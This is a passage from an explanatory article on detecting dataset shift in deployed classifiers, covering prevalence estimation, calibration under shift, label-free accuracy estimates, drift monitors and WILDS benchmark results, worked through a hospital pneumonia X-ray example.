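Inverting the confusion matrix discards information, since a patient with a 51% chance of pneumonia counts the same as one with a 99% chance. A maximum-likelihood method, which Marco Saerens and colleagues published in 2002, uses the probabilities themselves. It looks for the class proportions that make the new data most probable, by repeating two steps:

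1. Correct each new patient's probability for the current estimate of prevalence, using the odds formula.
2. Average the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate.

Suppose the X-ray classifier gives flagged patients a 50% chance of pneumonia and the others a 1.2% chance, both accurate at the old prevalence. If it flags 22% of the patients in the window, the estimate of the new prevalence starts at 10%, moves to 12.0%, 13.3% and 14.0%, and eventually settles at 15%. This matches the earlier answer because the classifier has only two possible outputs. A classifier with more finely graded outputs gives the method more information.

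The method needs calibrated probabilities because it uses them to infer how common each kind of X-ray is among ill and healthy patients. Suppose the classifier is overconfident and gives flagged patients a 60% chance of being ill when only 50% are. If nothing has changed and it flags the usual 18% of patients, the method estimates a prevalence of 13.7%. With 2,000 patients, the interval is about 12% to 16%, which excludes the true prevalence of 10% and sets off a false alarm.

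Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proposed recalibrating first. The usual technique, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw scores by one number T, fitted to labelled cases. This can reduce general overconfidence but often leaves a bias towards particular classes. Their preferred version adds a constant b for each class, so that the probability of class i is proportional to

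exp(z_i / T + b_i)

where z_i is the raw score.

One test used CIFAR-10 with severe random changes in class proportions, 8,000 labelled images and 8,000 new ones. Without recalibration, the median squared error of the estimated ratios was 0.0080 for maximum likelihood and 0.0009 for matrix inversion with probabilities. Temperature scaling lowered the maximum likelihood error only to 0.0069, but bias-corrected temperature scaling lowered it to 0.0002. The matrix inversion error stayed at about 0.0010.

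For mild shifts, maximum likelihood and inversion were nearly equal after recalibration. On a version of the task with 100 classes, a refinement of inversion was sometimes slightly better. A team that mainly wants to avoid false alarms about small changes therefore gains less from maximum likelihood than the main results suggest.

Alexandari and colleagues also found a way to avoid reporting a shift when nothing has changed. The method compares the new data with an old prevalence, and the natural choice is the share of ill patients among the old labels. They proved that, with enough data and no shift, the method returns the old prevalence only if the user sets that prevalence to the average of the classifier's predictions on old data. The overconfident X-ray classifier's average is 11.8%. If the hospital uses this as the old prevalence, the new estimate is also 11.8%. This is the wrong prevalence,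 but it correctly indicates no change.

The choice of old proportion can greatly affect accuracy. In a test on retinal photographs, researchers raised the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 90% and used the estimated proportions to correct the classifier after temperature scaling. Accuracy rose by 2 points when they used the average prediction as the old proportion, but fell by 92 points when they used the share among the labels. After bias-corrected recalibration, the two choices gave the same result.

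Later tests on other data also favour maximum likelihood. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) estimated the share of favourable opinions in samples of 500 Amazon reviews. When that share moved by 20 percentage points, the average error was about 6 points for simple counting, 4 for inversion and 2 for maximum likelihood. Inversion occasionally failed badly, mostly when one class made up 2% of the training data. In 46 of its 100 worst results, the estimated difference between the two error rates was below 0.05.

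### Recent work on intervals and moving proportions

*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) presents a method that accounts for uncertainty about error rates in the prevalence interval. It sorts the classifier's scores into eight bins with equal numbers of labelled cases, then jointly estimates the prevalence and how ill and healthy cases are each distributed across the bins. Because the bins depend only on the order of the scores, an overall bias towards one class does not harm the estimates. With fixed-width bins, the same bias made the intervals wider but less likely to contain the true value.

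They compared it with 11 other methods on simulated data, HIV antibody data and text reviews. Its 90% intervals were the narrowest that still contained the true prevalence often enough, provided the classifier was strong and the labelled sample was more than half the size of the new sample. Maximum likelihood, with intervals from resampling both the labelled and the new cases, came second. It matched or slightly beat the new method on two review datasets with 250 labelled cases and 1,000 new ones.

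These intervals describe the share of ill patients within the window, but an alarm is meant to signal a change in the population. With 200 patients and known error rates, a 95% interval for the window would run from about 10% to 20%, compared with 8% to 22% for the population, because it leaves out random variation in which patients came in. A monitor that alarmed whenever the window's interval excluded 10% would raise a false alarm in about 13% of unchanged windows instead of 5%. The method also estimates the population's prevalence, and a monitor should use that estimate.

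*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that existing methods typically assume a batch of new cases and do not handle class proportions that change continuously. According to Lipton and colleagues, a longer window reduces sampling error but makes the prevalence estimate less current.

Suppose the hospital sees 200 patients a week and prevalence climbs by one point a week until it reaches 20%. Data from the latest week alone give an interval for prevalence roughly 15 points wide. Pooling the last ten weeks narrows it to about 13% to 18%, which contains the average over those weeks (15.5%) but excludes the current 20%.

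Some methods update continuously instead. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses the classifier's predictions to approximate a likelihood ratio and accumulates evidence of a change with each new case. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) estimates the class proportions themselves. Both still rely on the label shift assumption.

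### A narrow interval around a wrong answer

Now suppose that prevalence stays at 10%, but the hospital installs a new scanner that makes more healthy lungs look cloudy. The false positive rate rises from 10% to 15%, and the classifier flags 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 22.5% of patients. The hospital doesn't know this and uses the old rates:

(0.225 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 15.6%

With 2,000 patients, the 95% interval is about 13% to 18%, which looks convincing but is wrong. With 20,000 patients, it shrinks to between 15% and 16%. The interval measures how much the estimate would vary if the hospital drew other patients from the same population. Those patients would all go through the same scanner, so the interval doesn't include the error the scanner causes. Resampling does not help. The method from Igiraneza and colleagues doesn't help either, because it assumes that scores within each class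 have not changed.

Acting on this estimate would do harm. If the hospital corrects its probabilities for a prevalence of 15.6%, a flagged patient's estimated chance of pneumonia rises from 50% to 62.5%. The real chance has fallen to 40%, because more of the flagged patients are healthy. Doctors who treat above 55% would start treating every flagged patient, even though the uncorrected estimate of 50% was closer to the real chance.

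*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls a change of scanner an acquisition shift, while González and colleagues count a changed sensor as covariate shift. Strictly, the term covariate shift applies only if a given image has the same probability of showing disease before and after the change. Either way, the estimate of class proportions fails because healthy patients' X-rays look different after the change.

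In the blood-marker example, inversion gives a prevalence of 20% and averaging the classifier's calibrated probabilities gives 13.1%, whatever caused the shift. The true prevalence under covariate shift is 13.1%, and González and colleagues expect averaging to be the best choice when the shift is purely covariate. Choosing an estimator therefore requires an assumption about the cause. González and colleagues tested methods under several kinds of shift and found none robust to all of them.

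### Checks on the assumption

Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that needs no new labels. The hospital reweights its old labelled patients so that ill patients make up 15.6% of the total weight, then uses MMD to compare the reweighted set of X-rays with the new one. If only prevalence has changed, the two sets should differ by no more than sampling error.

The comparison has to use more than the flags, because the flagged shares will always match. Reweighting the old patients to 15.6% gives a flagged share of 0.156 × 0.90 + 0.844 × 0.10, or 22.5%, which matches the new data exactly because 15.6% was calculated to produce that match. Image features can reveal the scanner because the estimate was not fitted to them.

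Roschewitz and colleagues built an automatic version. When their combined detector finds a shift, it estimates the new class proportions, resamples the reference images to match them and tests the image features again. If the difference disappears, the software reports a prevalence shift. Otherwise, it reports a covariate shift and then tests the classifier's outputs to determine whether prevalence has also changed.

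The software correctly identified 85% of simulated prevalence shifts with 500 new images and 95% with 1,000. For changes of scanner or image source, its accuracy averaged 89% with 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms. When both kinds of change occurred together, it was correct 85% of the time with 1,000 images.

The software can raise a false alarm about prevalence in two ways. With few images, the feature test may miss a scanner change, and the software then attributes the shift to prevalence. The last step can also cause a false alarm in the X-ray example, where the outputs differ before the adjustment and may match after it. The software could then report that prevalence had changed along with the scanner, even though prevalence had stayed at 10%. Roschewitz and colleagues' scanner changes often had little effect on the outputs, so their results provide little evidence about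 this case.

An easier check uses records of how each image was made. If the hospital still uses some old scanners, it can compare the share of images flagged from old and new scanners. An outbreak should raise the share for both, as long as similar patients go to each, while a fault in the new scanners raises it only for those.

When such records are missing, the hospital can use a few labels to distinguish a rise in prevalence from a scanner fault. If prevalence had risen to 15.6%, about 62% of flagged patients would be ill, compared with 40% if the scanner were at fault. The hospital could give 50 randomly chosen flagged patients a confirming test and conclude that the scanner is at fault if no more than 25 are ill. With this rule, it would choose the right explanation about 95% of the time.

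## Estimating accuracy from the classifier's own confidence

Most classifiers give a probability with each answer. If those probabilities are calibrated, their average estimates the classifier's accuracy without labels. The hospital's X-ray classifier flags 18% of patients and is 50% confident that each is ill. It clears the other 82% and is 98.8% confident that each is healthy. Its average confidence is 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988, or 90%, which matches its accuracy. The hospital could compute this average every day and raise an alarm when it drops below a set threshold. The alarm would then indicate a drop in estimated accuracy, which is what staff care about, and not only a change in the data.

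### Missed damage and daily false alarms

Suppose a classifier's accuracy and average confidence are both 92%, and the monitor raises an alarm when average confidence falls below 85%. A shift then cuts accuracy to 70% but average confidence only to 90%. The classifier now makes almost four times as many mistakes, but the monitor raises no alarm because average confidence is still above 85%.

Another classifier is also right 92% of the time but is underconfident, with an average confidence of 80%. With the same 85% alarm threshold, it sets off an alarm every day even though nothing has changed.

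The daily false alarm is easy to stop. The team can track the change in average confidence instead of its level:

estimated accuracy = old accuracy − (old average confidence − new average confidence)

For the underconfident classifier, this gives 92% on every normal day. For the damaged one, it gives 90% (92 − 2), which is still 20 points too high. Subtracting a constant bias cannot reveal mistakes the classifier makes with full confidence.

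Confidence can also fall while accuracy holds steady. If an outbreak raises the prevalence of pneumonia from 10% to 15%, the X-ray classifier is still right 90% of the time, but it flags more patients and its average confidence drops to 88%. The monitor would falsely report a loss of accuracy. Correcting the probabilities for the new prevalence brings the average back to 90%.

Calibration depends on the mix of cases, so it can fail even under pure covariate shift. Suppose a classifier gives 80% confidence to two kinds of case, and is right on 95% of one kind and 65% of the other. If the two are equally common, it is right 80% of the time overall, so its confidence is calibrated. If only the harder kind arrives, it still gives 80% confidence but is right 65% of the time. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that models calibrated on old data frequently become unreliable under covariate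 shift for this kind of reason.

A classifier's confidence scores can help rank cases by how likely they are to be wrong, even when the average score is a poor estimate of accuracy. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared ways of spotting a classifier's individual mistakes under many kinds of shift and found that the plain confidence score did best overall. Staff who investigate an alarm can therefore start with the least confident cases.

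### How calibration holds up under shift

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting cases into bins by confidence. If bin b holds n_b of the N cases, the expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

The gap between overall accuracy and average confidence is at most this sum. It can be smaller because overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another. The ECE is therefore an upper bound on the error of a monitor that estimates accuracy from average confidence.

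*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration could get worse in modern networks even as they made fewer mistakes. It recommended temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a number T. With two classes, a T of 2 turns a confidence of 95% into 81%. The chosen class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out.

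Temperature scaling would correct the underconfident classifier, since a T below 1 would raise its average confidence to 92%. It would not help the damaged classifier, which was already calibrated on the old data, so its fitted T would be close to 1.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparative study of this problem. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also used records of clicks on online ads, replacing a growing share of the categories with random ones. Each cell of the table gives the median ECE over the shifted datasets, followed by the upper quartile, both in percentage points.

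| Data | Plain network | With temperature scaling | Average of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.7 / 28.8 | 4.9 / 18.0 | 3.7 / 11.0 |
| ImageNet | 10.2 / 16.4 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 3.2 / 5.3 |
| Advertisement clicks | 9.7 / 13.5 | 11.3 / 14.9 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

Temperature scaling helped on images but made calibration worse on the advertisement data. Even on CIFAR-10, its error reached 18 points or more for a quarter of the corruptions, which is too much for a monitor meant to detect a five-point loss. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, worked better on images. Five networks gave most of the benefit, and doubling the size of a single network did not help.

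### What recalibration achieves on real shifts

Artificial corruptions may not behave like the changes that occur in deployment. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on more realistic changes. The medical tests used mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays from a different source, retinal photographs from other countries and cameras, and tissue slides with different staining. Other tests used images from wildlife cameras in new places, unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes, and drawings in place of photographs. They combined five training methods with ten recalibration methods.

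For single classifiers, the most effective fix was to include images unrelated to the task when recalibrating. The researchers took photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the labelled validation images, and labelled each with equal probability for every class. They then fitted T to both sets together. Confident predictions on textures worsen the fit, so adding the textures tends to raise T and lower confidence.

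On all eight tasks, the methods that included textures gave the best calibration on shifted data. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more complex method designed for shift. Temperature scaling with textures worked even for medical images, which look nothing like textures.

This recalibration worsened calibration on unshifted data in several tasks, sometimes substantially. The trade-off appeared with retinal photographs, chest X-rays and tissue slides. A classifier whose confidence has been lowered can raise false alarms, like the underconfident one that crossed the 85% line every day. A team that recalibrates in this way should set its alarm line afterwards, based on the confidence it sees in ordinary weeks.

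Changes to training can also help. Label smoothing trains the classifier to predict with slightly less than full certainty, and entropy regularisation penalises it for concentrating its probability on one class. Without later recalibration, combining the two gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and half the ECE of ordinary training on two of them. After recalibration, though, no training method was consistently better than ordinary training.

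Classifiers built on foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images, were better calibrated with and without shift. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models and larger pretraining collections both improve calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute the better calibration to pretraining, because among networks trained from scratch, the larger ones tended to be worse calibrated.

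Ensembles of three models improved calibration further. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging worked best under shift. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, so the advice about textures applies only to single classifiers. The study did not run a monitor, so it gives no false alarm rates for any of these repairs.

A classifier can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on a rare class. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, recalibrate each class separately, which lets them estimate measures other than accuracy. For the X-ray classifier, 180 patients flagged at a 50% probability of illness give an estimated 90 correct flags, and 820 patients cleared at 1.2% give about 10 missed cases. The estimated F1 score is 2 × 90 / (180 + 100), or 0.64. This estimate is wrong if the probabilities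 for ill patients are wrong, even when average confidence matches accuracy.

### A learned threshold on confidence

Garg and colleagues avoid averaging probabilities altogether. Their method, average thresholded confidence, replaces the average with a count:

1. Run the classifier on labelled reference cases and measure its error rate, say 8%.
2. Find the confidence t that exactly 8% of those cases fall below.
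3. In each new window, take the share of cases below t as the estimated error rate.

If 30% of new cases fall below the confidence threshold t, the estimated accuracy is 70%. The estimate is right as long as the number of cases below t equals the number of errors, even if they aren't the same cases. An underconfident classifier gets a lower t, so its underconfidence doesn't cause a false alarm every day. Counting cases below t can also detect damage that barely changes average confidence. If many cases slip from just above t to just below it, average confidence may fall by two points while the estimated error rate rises from 8% to 30%.

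Garg and colleagues tested the method on photographs and text. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for one type of network. The last three columns show results after temperature scaling. The learned threshold is applied to entropy, which measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability across the classes, instead of to the top probability.

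| Shift | Average confidence, no scaling | Average confidence, scaled | Change in confidence | Learned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 16.5 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 24.6 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Living things, unseen subtypes | 35.7 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Objects, unseen subtypes | 41.7 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

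The learned threshold had the smallest error in every row, but its error of 11 to 18 points on unseen subtypes is still too large to base an alarm on. Temperature scaling did not always help. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, it raised the learned threshold's error from 2.6 to 4.9 points.

The method also provably works in a simple model with two features, one that always indicates the correct class and one that is only correlated with it. The estimate stays correct if only the second feature becomes less reliable. If the first feature's values also shrink towards the boundary between the classes, the method overestimates accuracy, so a monitor would raise the alarm too late.

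An accuracy estimate varies by chance like any other test statistic. With an 8% error rate, 1,000 reference cases and windows of 400, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points around the reference accuracy when nothing has changed. An alarm line 2.7 points below the reference accuracy would cause false alarms in about 5% of unchanged windows, compared with about a quarter for a line one point below.

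### Reweighting old cases

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the team can estimate accuracy from old labelled cases by giving more weight to those that resemble the new ones. Each old case x gets the weight w(x) = Q(x) / P(x), its frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the old, and

estimated error rate = average of w(x) × (1 if the classifier was wrong on x, 0 if it was right)

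Suppose 80% of the old patients were young and 20% were elderly, and the classifier classified 95% of the young and 80% of the elderly correctly, for an overall accuracy of 92%. If 80% of the new patients are elderly, each elderly patient in the old data gets a weight of 4 and each young one a weight of 0.25. The estimated accuracy on the new patients is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 80%, or 83%. This calculation doesn't use the classifier's confidence, so overconfidence cannot distort it.

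The method needs labelled old cases of every kind that appears in the new data. It also becomes less precise as the weights grow more unequal. In the example, 1,000 old patients carry about as much information as 308 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula (Σw)² / Σw². If only ten of the 1,000 had been elderly, the estimate would depend mostly on those ten. A team can spot this problem by looking at the weights, without any labels.

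Q(x) / P(x) is hard to estimate because real cases have many features. Leest and colleagues mention computing weights only for a few groups that matter for the classifier's errors, but the choice of groups is then an assumption too. When Garg and colleagues grouped cases by the classifier's confidence alone, the reweighted accuracy estimate was off by 27 points on living things of unseen subtypes. Cases with the same confidence had become harder to classify, which weights based on confidence cannot correct for.

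When data changes gradually, accuracy can also be estimated by carrying the original labels forward. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) does this by matching each batch of unlabelled cases to the batch before it. It also computes an uncertainty range for the accuracy estimate and triggers new labelling when the range is too wide. The matching relies on small changes between batches, so a sudden change can lead to wrong labels.

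### Alarms based on abstention

A classifier can abstain when its confidence is below a threshold θ. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* builds a shift detector from coverage. The detector picks ten target coverages between 10% and 100%. For each, it uses the reference sample to find a θ and a lower bound on coverage that should hold for normal data with 99% confidence. In deployment, it measures coverage in each window, averages the shortfalls below the ten bounds, and tests whether the result is greater than zero.

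The researchers used 49,000 ImageNet photographs as the reference sample and tested three networks. Given one shifted and one unshifted window of 50 images, the detector scored the shifted one higher 94% to 95% of the time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's probabilities did so 82% to 89% of the time. With windows of 1,000 images, both were almost perfect. The new detector was also much faster because it stores only the ten thresholds and bounds. With a simulated reference sample of a million images, one check took about 0.5 milliseconds, compared with 95 seconds for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

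These scores measure how well the detector ranks windows, but the paper does not report how often the detector raises an alarm on unshifted windows at a stated significance level. That rate is probably too high, for two reasons. The bounds apply to the whole population, but coverage in a window of 50 images can easily differ from its expected value by seven percentage points. The final test also counts each image ten times, once per threshold, and treats the counts as independent observations. By a rough calculation, a nominal 5% test on windows of 50 would raise an alarm in more than 20% of unshifted windows. A team can keep the detector's score but set the alarm threshold using simulated unshifted windows.

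Even with a correct threshold, the detector would still raise alarms about harmless shifts. Shrinking the photographs to 90% of their size lowered one network's accuracy by 1.8 points, and with windows of 1,000 the detector separated the shrunken photographs from normal ones perfectly. A team that tolerates a five-point loss would not need that alarm. The detector responds only when confidence falls, so it misses shifts that make the classifier more confident, including those that make it confidently wrong.

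### The same X-rays with different accuracy

All these methods can fail for a reason that better calibration or more data would not fix. Suppose the share of patients the X-ray classifier flags rises from 18% to 30%. A pneumonia outbreak that raises prevalence from 10% to 25% could cause this. So could wildfire smoke that leaves 15% of patients with harmless shadows that look exactly like pneumonia, while prevalence stays at 10%. In both cases, a quarter of the X-rays look like those of pneumonia patients and the rest look like those of healthy ones.

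| Per 1,000 patients | Before | Outbreak | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 250 | 100 |
| Flagged | 180 | 300 | 300 |
| Flagged and ill | 90 | 225 | 90 |
| Ill but missed | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 84% | 84% |

The two sets of X-rays have the same distribution, so any method that uses only unlabelled X-rays must give the same answer for both, apart from chance variation. Average confidence gives 84%, which is six points too low in the outbreak and six too high in the smoke. An estimate that assumes label shift gives 90%, which is right in the outbreak but 12 points too high in the smoke. Any single estimate will be off by at least six points in one of the two cases. If the hospital tolerates a five-point loss, a monitor should alarm in the smoke but not in the outbreak, so one that gives the same answer for both will be wrong in one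 of them.

Garg and colleagues prove more generally that knowing the old data and the new inputs perfectly is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. The assumptions about the shift must also allow only one possible relationship between inputs and labels. If they allow two, some classifier has a different accuracy under each. Assuming either label shift or covariate shift is enough to meet this condition.

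Recalibrating without labels has the same limitation. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) derives such a correction for networks that classify linked items, but the correction is only as reliable as the estimate of accuracy on the new data that it requires. An estimate based on confidence would itself depend on calibration.

Each method therefore needs an assumption that staff have to judge from outside the data:

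| Method | What must be true | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Cases with a given confidence are right as often as before | Alarms in ordinary weeks, or fresh labels that contradict the average |
| Change in average confidence | Accuracy and confidence fall by the same number of points | Steady confidence while complaints or corrections increase |
| Learned threshold | The share of cases below the threshold still equals the error rate | Fresh labels reveal many mistakes above it, or few mistakes overall when many cases fall below it |
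| Reweighting | Each input keeps its chance of each label, and the old data cover all new cases | A few old cases carry most of the weight, or accuracy within a group changes |
| Matching batch to batch | The data change in small steps | Wide uncertainty ranges, or a sudden jump between batches |
| Coverage bounds | Harmful shifts lower confidence and harmless ones do not | Alarms without any loss of accuracy, or mistakes made with high confidence |

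Most of these signs require labels, but a few labels can be enough. Confirming tests can distinguish an outbreak from a scanner fault. Here, only about 20 randomly chosen flagged patients would have to be tested, because 75% of flagged patients are ill in the outbreak and 30% in the smoke.

### Monitoring calibration once labels arrive

A team with a steady supply of labels can monitor calibration directly. This can reveal changes that counting errors would not, such as a rise in pneumonia that leaves the X-ray classifier's accuracy at 90% but makes its predicted probabilities of the disease too low.

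*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, a monitor designed for models that predict a whole distribution of outcomes, such as a range of possible prices. For each case, it records the probability the model gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If the model is calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A yes-or-no classifier needs a random step to produce similar values. For a patient with a 20% predicted chance of illness, the monitor could draw a random number between 0 and 0.8 if the patient is healthy, and between 0.8 and 1 if ill.

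Like a conformal test martingale, PITMonitor then bets on the ranks of these values, so its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. It requires only that the values keep the same distribution, even if they are not evenly spread, so a classifier that has always been underconfident does not set off an alarm.

Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 cases for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the data and spread.

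An older detector, ADWIN, did better on this test, with false alarms in 0.9% of streams and delays of 27, 27 and 115 cases. But it has no guarantee for monitoring without an end date, so its false alarms could accumulate in longer streams. Four of the other six detectors raised false alarms in more than 90% of streams at their default settings. All these results come from a model that predicts a number, so the delays for a classifier could be quite different.

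The guarantee assumes independent cases, so seasonal changes in calibration can cause extra false alarms. PITMonitor also alarms when calibration improves, so staff have to check the recorded values to tell whether it improved or worsened. Like other monitors that bet on ranks, it may take longer to detect a change after a long stable period, or may miss it. If the team cares only about deterioration, it can instead apply Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor to the Brier score, with a tolerance for how much worse the probabilities may become.

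## What the WILDS benchmark found about real shifts

Many of the shifts in the experiments so far were artificial, such as added noise or a class with some of its images removed. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets in which the data change for ordinary reasons, such as a new hospital, camera, country or user, or the passage of time. They used the datasets to test classifiers and training methods, but not shift detectors, so the paper provides no false alarm rates. *WILDS* shows how much harm real shifts can do, and also describes several shifts that were left out because they did little harm.

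### How far performance fell

The table gives the results of standard training, in percentages except for the poverty task. Higher is better in every row.

| Task | What changes | Measure | Without the shift | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Animals in wildlife photographs | Camera | F1 score, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
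| Toxic online comments | Group mentioned | Accuracy, average and worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Genetic treatment of cells | Batch of experiments | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Properties of molecules | Molecular structure | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| Wheat heads in field images | Country | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Land use in satellite images | Year and region | Accuracy in worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
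| Poverty in satellite images | Country | Correlation with surveys | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Star ratings of Amazon reviews | Reviewer | Accuracy, average and 10th percentile of reviewers | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Code completion | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The tumour data consist of about 450,000 small image patches from 50 slides of lymph node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Half the patches contain tumour, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Koh and colleagues trained the classifier on three hospitals, used the fourth to choose its settings and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy had already fallen to 84.9% at the fourth hospital.

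The 70.3% accuracy at the fifth hospital is an average over ten training runs that differed only in random seed. The standard deviation across runs was 6.4 points, so the change of hospital reduced accuracy much more for some classifiers than for others. Accuracy at the fourth hospital did not reliably predict which classifiers would do poorly at the fifth. A detector that compares only the images would raise the same alarm for all ten.

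The toxicity figures illustrate a different problem, because both come from the same set of comments. The 56.0% is the accuracy on comments with the combination of mentioned group (such as Muslim or female) and correct label (toxic or non-toxic) that the classifier handled worst. If the share of such comments rose from 1% to 11% of the total, overall accuracy would fall only from 92.2% to about 88.5%. A monitor set to raise an alarm when overall accuracy drops by more than five points would miss this change, although the classifier gets 44% of these comments wrong.

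Shifts can also combine. In the satellite data, the gap in accuracy between regions appeared only when Koh and colleagues tested on later years. One classifier trained on images from before 2013 reached 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa on images from 2016 onwards.

### Training methods that were meant to help

Koh and colleagues compared standard training, which minimises the average error, with three methods that use the source of each training case. CORAL trains the network to produce features with similar averages and correlations across sources, such as hospitals. Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, penalises features that need a different final classifier for each source. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever source or group currently has the largest error.

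At the fifth hospital, standard training reached 70.3%, compared with 68.4% for Group DRO, 64.2% for IRM and 59.5% for CORAL. Each method was run ten times and results varied widely between runs, so Group DRO's two-point gap could easily be chance, but CORAL's 11-point gap probably is not. On the wildlife photographs, CORAL scored 32.8, slightly above standard training's 31.0, while IRM and Group DRO scored well below standard training.

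Toxic comment classification was the exception, as Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0% by giving more weight to comments that are rare in the training data. Preparing a classifier for a new hospital is harder because the training data contain no cases from it.

### What pretrained models have changed

Accuracy at detecting tumours still falls when researchers train a network from scratch. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network of the same type reached 96.6% accuracy on new patches from the three training hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two.

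Pretrained models can do much better. In *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) used Phikon, a network already trained on about 40 million tissue images, to turn each patch into a list of numbers. They then fitted several classifiers to those numbers. A Gaussian process, which averages over many plausible classifiers instead of choosing one, reached 97.3% at the fifth hospital, higher than the 93.2% that Koh and colleagues measured at the training hospitals.

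Pretraining was not enough by itself, however. A small neural network fitted to the same numbers reached only 81.1%, about the same as a network trained from scratch (81.7%), although Zheng and colleagues ran each only once. Given one random tumour patch and one random normal patch, the small network scored the tumour patch higher 95.6% of the time, but at the usual 50% threshold it missed 37.7% of tumour patches.

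Because half of the patches contain tumour, these misses account for almost all of the network's mistakes. They also led it to flag about 31% of patches when 50% contained tumour. A hospital that assumed label shift would conclude that tumours had become rarer. The network's expected calibration error was 19 percentage points, compared with 2 for the Gaussian process, and it was very confident in many of its mistakes. A monitor based on average confidence would therefore probably have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

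Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, compared eight pretrained models on the same five hospitals. He trained a simple classifier on each model's features at one hospital and tested it at another, for all 20 ordered pairs. The average chance that a classifier ranked a tumour patch above a normal one ranged from 88.5% for CLIP, a general model of images and text, to 99.6% for Virchow2, a model trained on tissue images. These scores do not measure how many patches a classifier would get wrong at a fixed threshold, as the small network's 95.6% illustrates.

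Koyun also found that a classifier's calibration depended more on the hospital where it was used than on the hospital that supplied its training data. Good calibration at one new hospital is therefore weak evidence that the classifier will be well calibrated at another.

Progress on toxic comments has been smaller. In *UNMASK* (2026), standard training gave the pretrained language models BERT and RoBERTa worst-group accuracies of 59.0% and 55.7%. The best correction raised both to about 72%, close to the 70.0% from Group DRO. Both models are several years old and small by current standards, so these results may not hold for the strongest language models of 2026.

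Further training can undo some of the benefit of pretraining. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* that training CLIP on a particular task makes it more accurate on data like the new training set, but often less accurate on data that differ from it. Their method limits this loss by discouraging the network from using features that the original network did not use for the same image. It did at least as well as the best existing methods on ImageNet and its shifted versions.

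These results change which shifts count as harmful. The fifth hospital's images differ from the training images as much as they did in 2020, so a detector that compares pixels will still raise an alarm. The original classifier lost more than 20 points of accuracy on those images, but the shift is probably harmless for the best classifier from Zheng and colleagues.

### The shifts that WILDS left out

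Koh and colleagues looked at several other real shifts and excluded them because performance fell little or not at all. In one dataset, the classifier identifies which of nine kinds of object, such as buses or pedestrians, appear in each photograph taken from a car. About half of the training photographs showed daytime scenes and none of the test photographs did, yet accuracy rose from 87.1% to 89.7%. When the researchers trained a classifier on photographs from New York and tested it on photographs from California, accuracy fell only from 87.9% to 86.9%.

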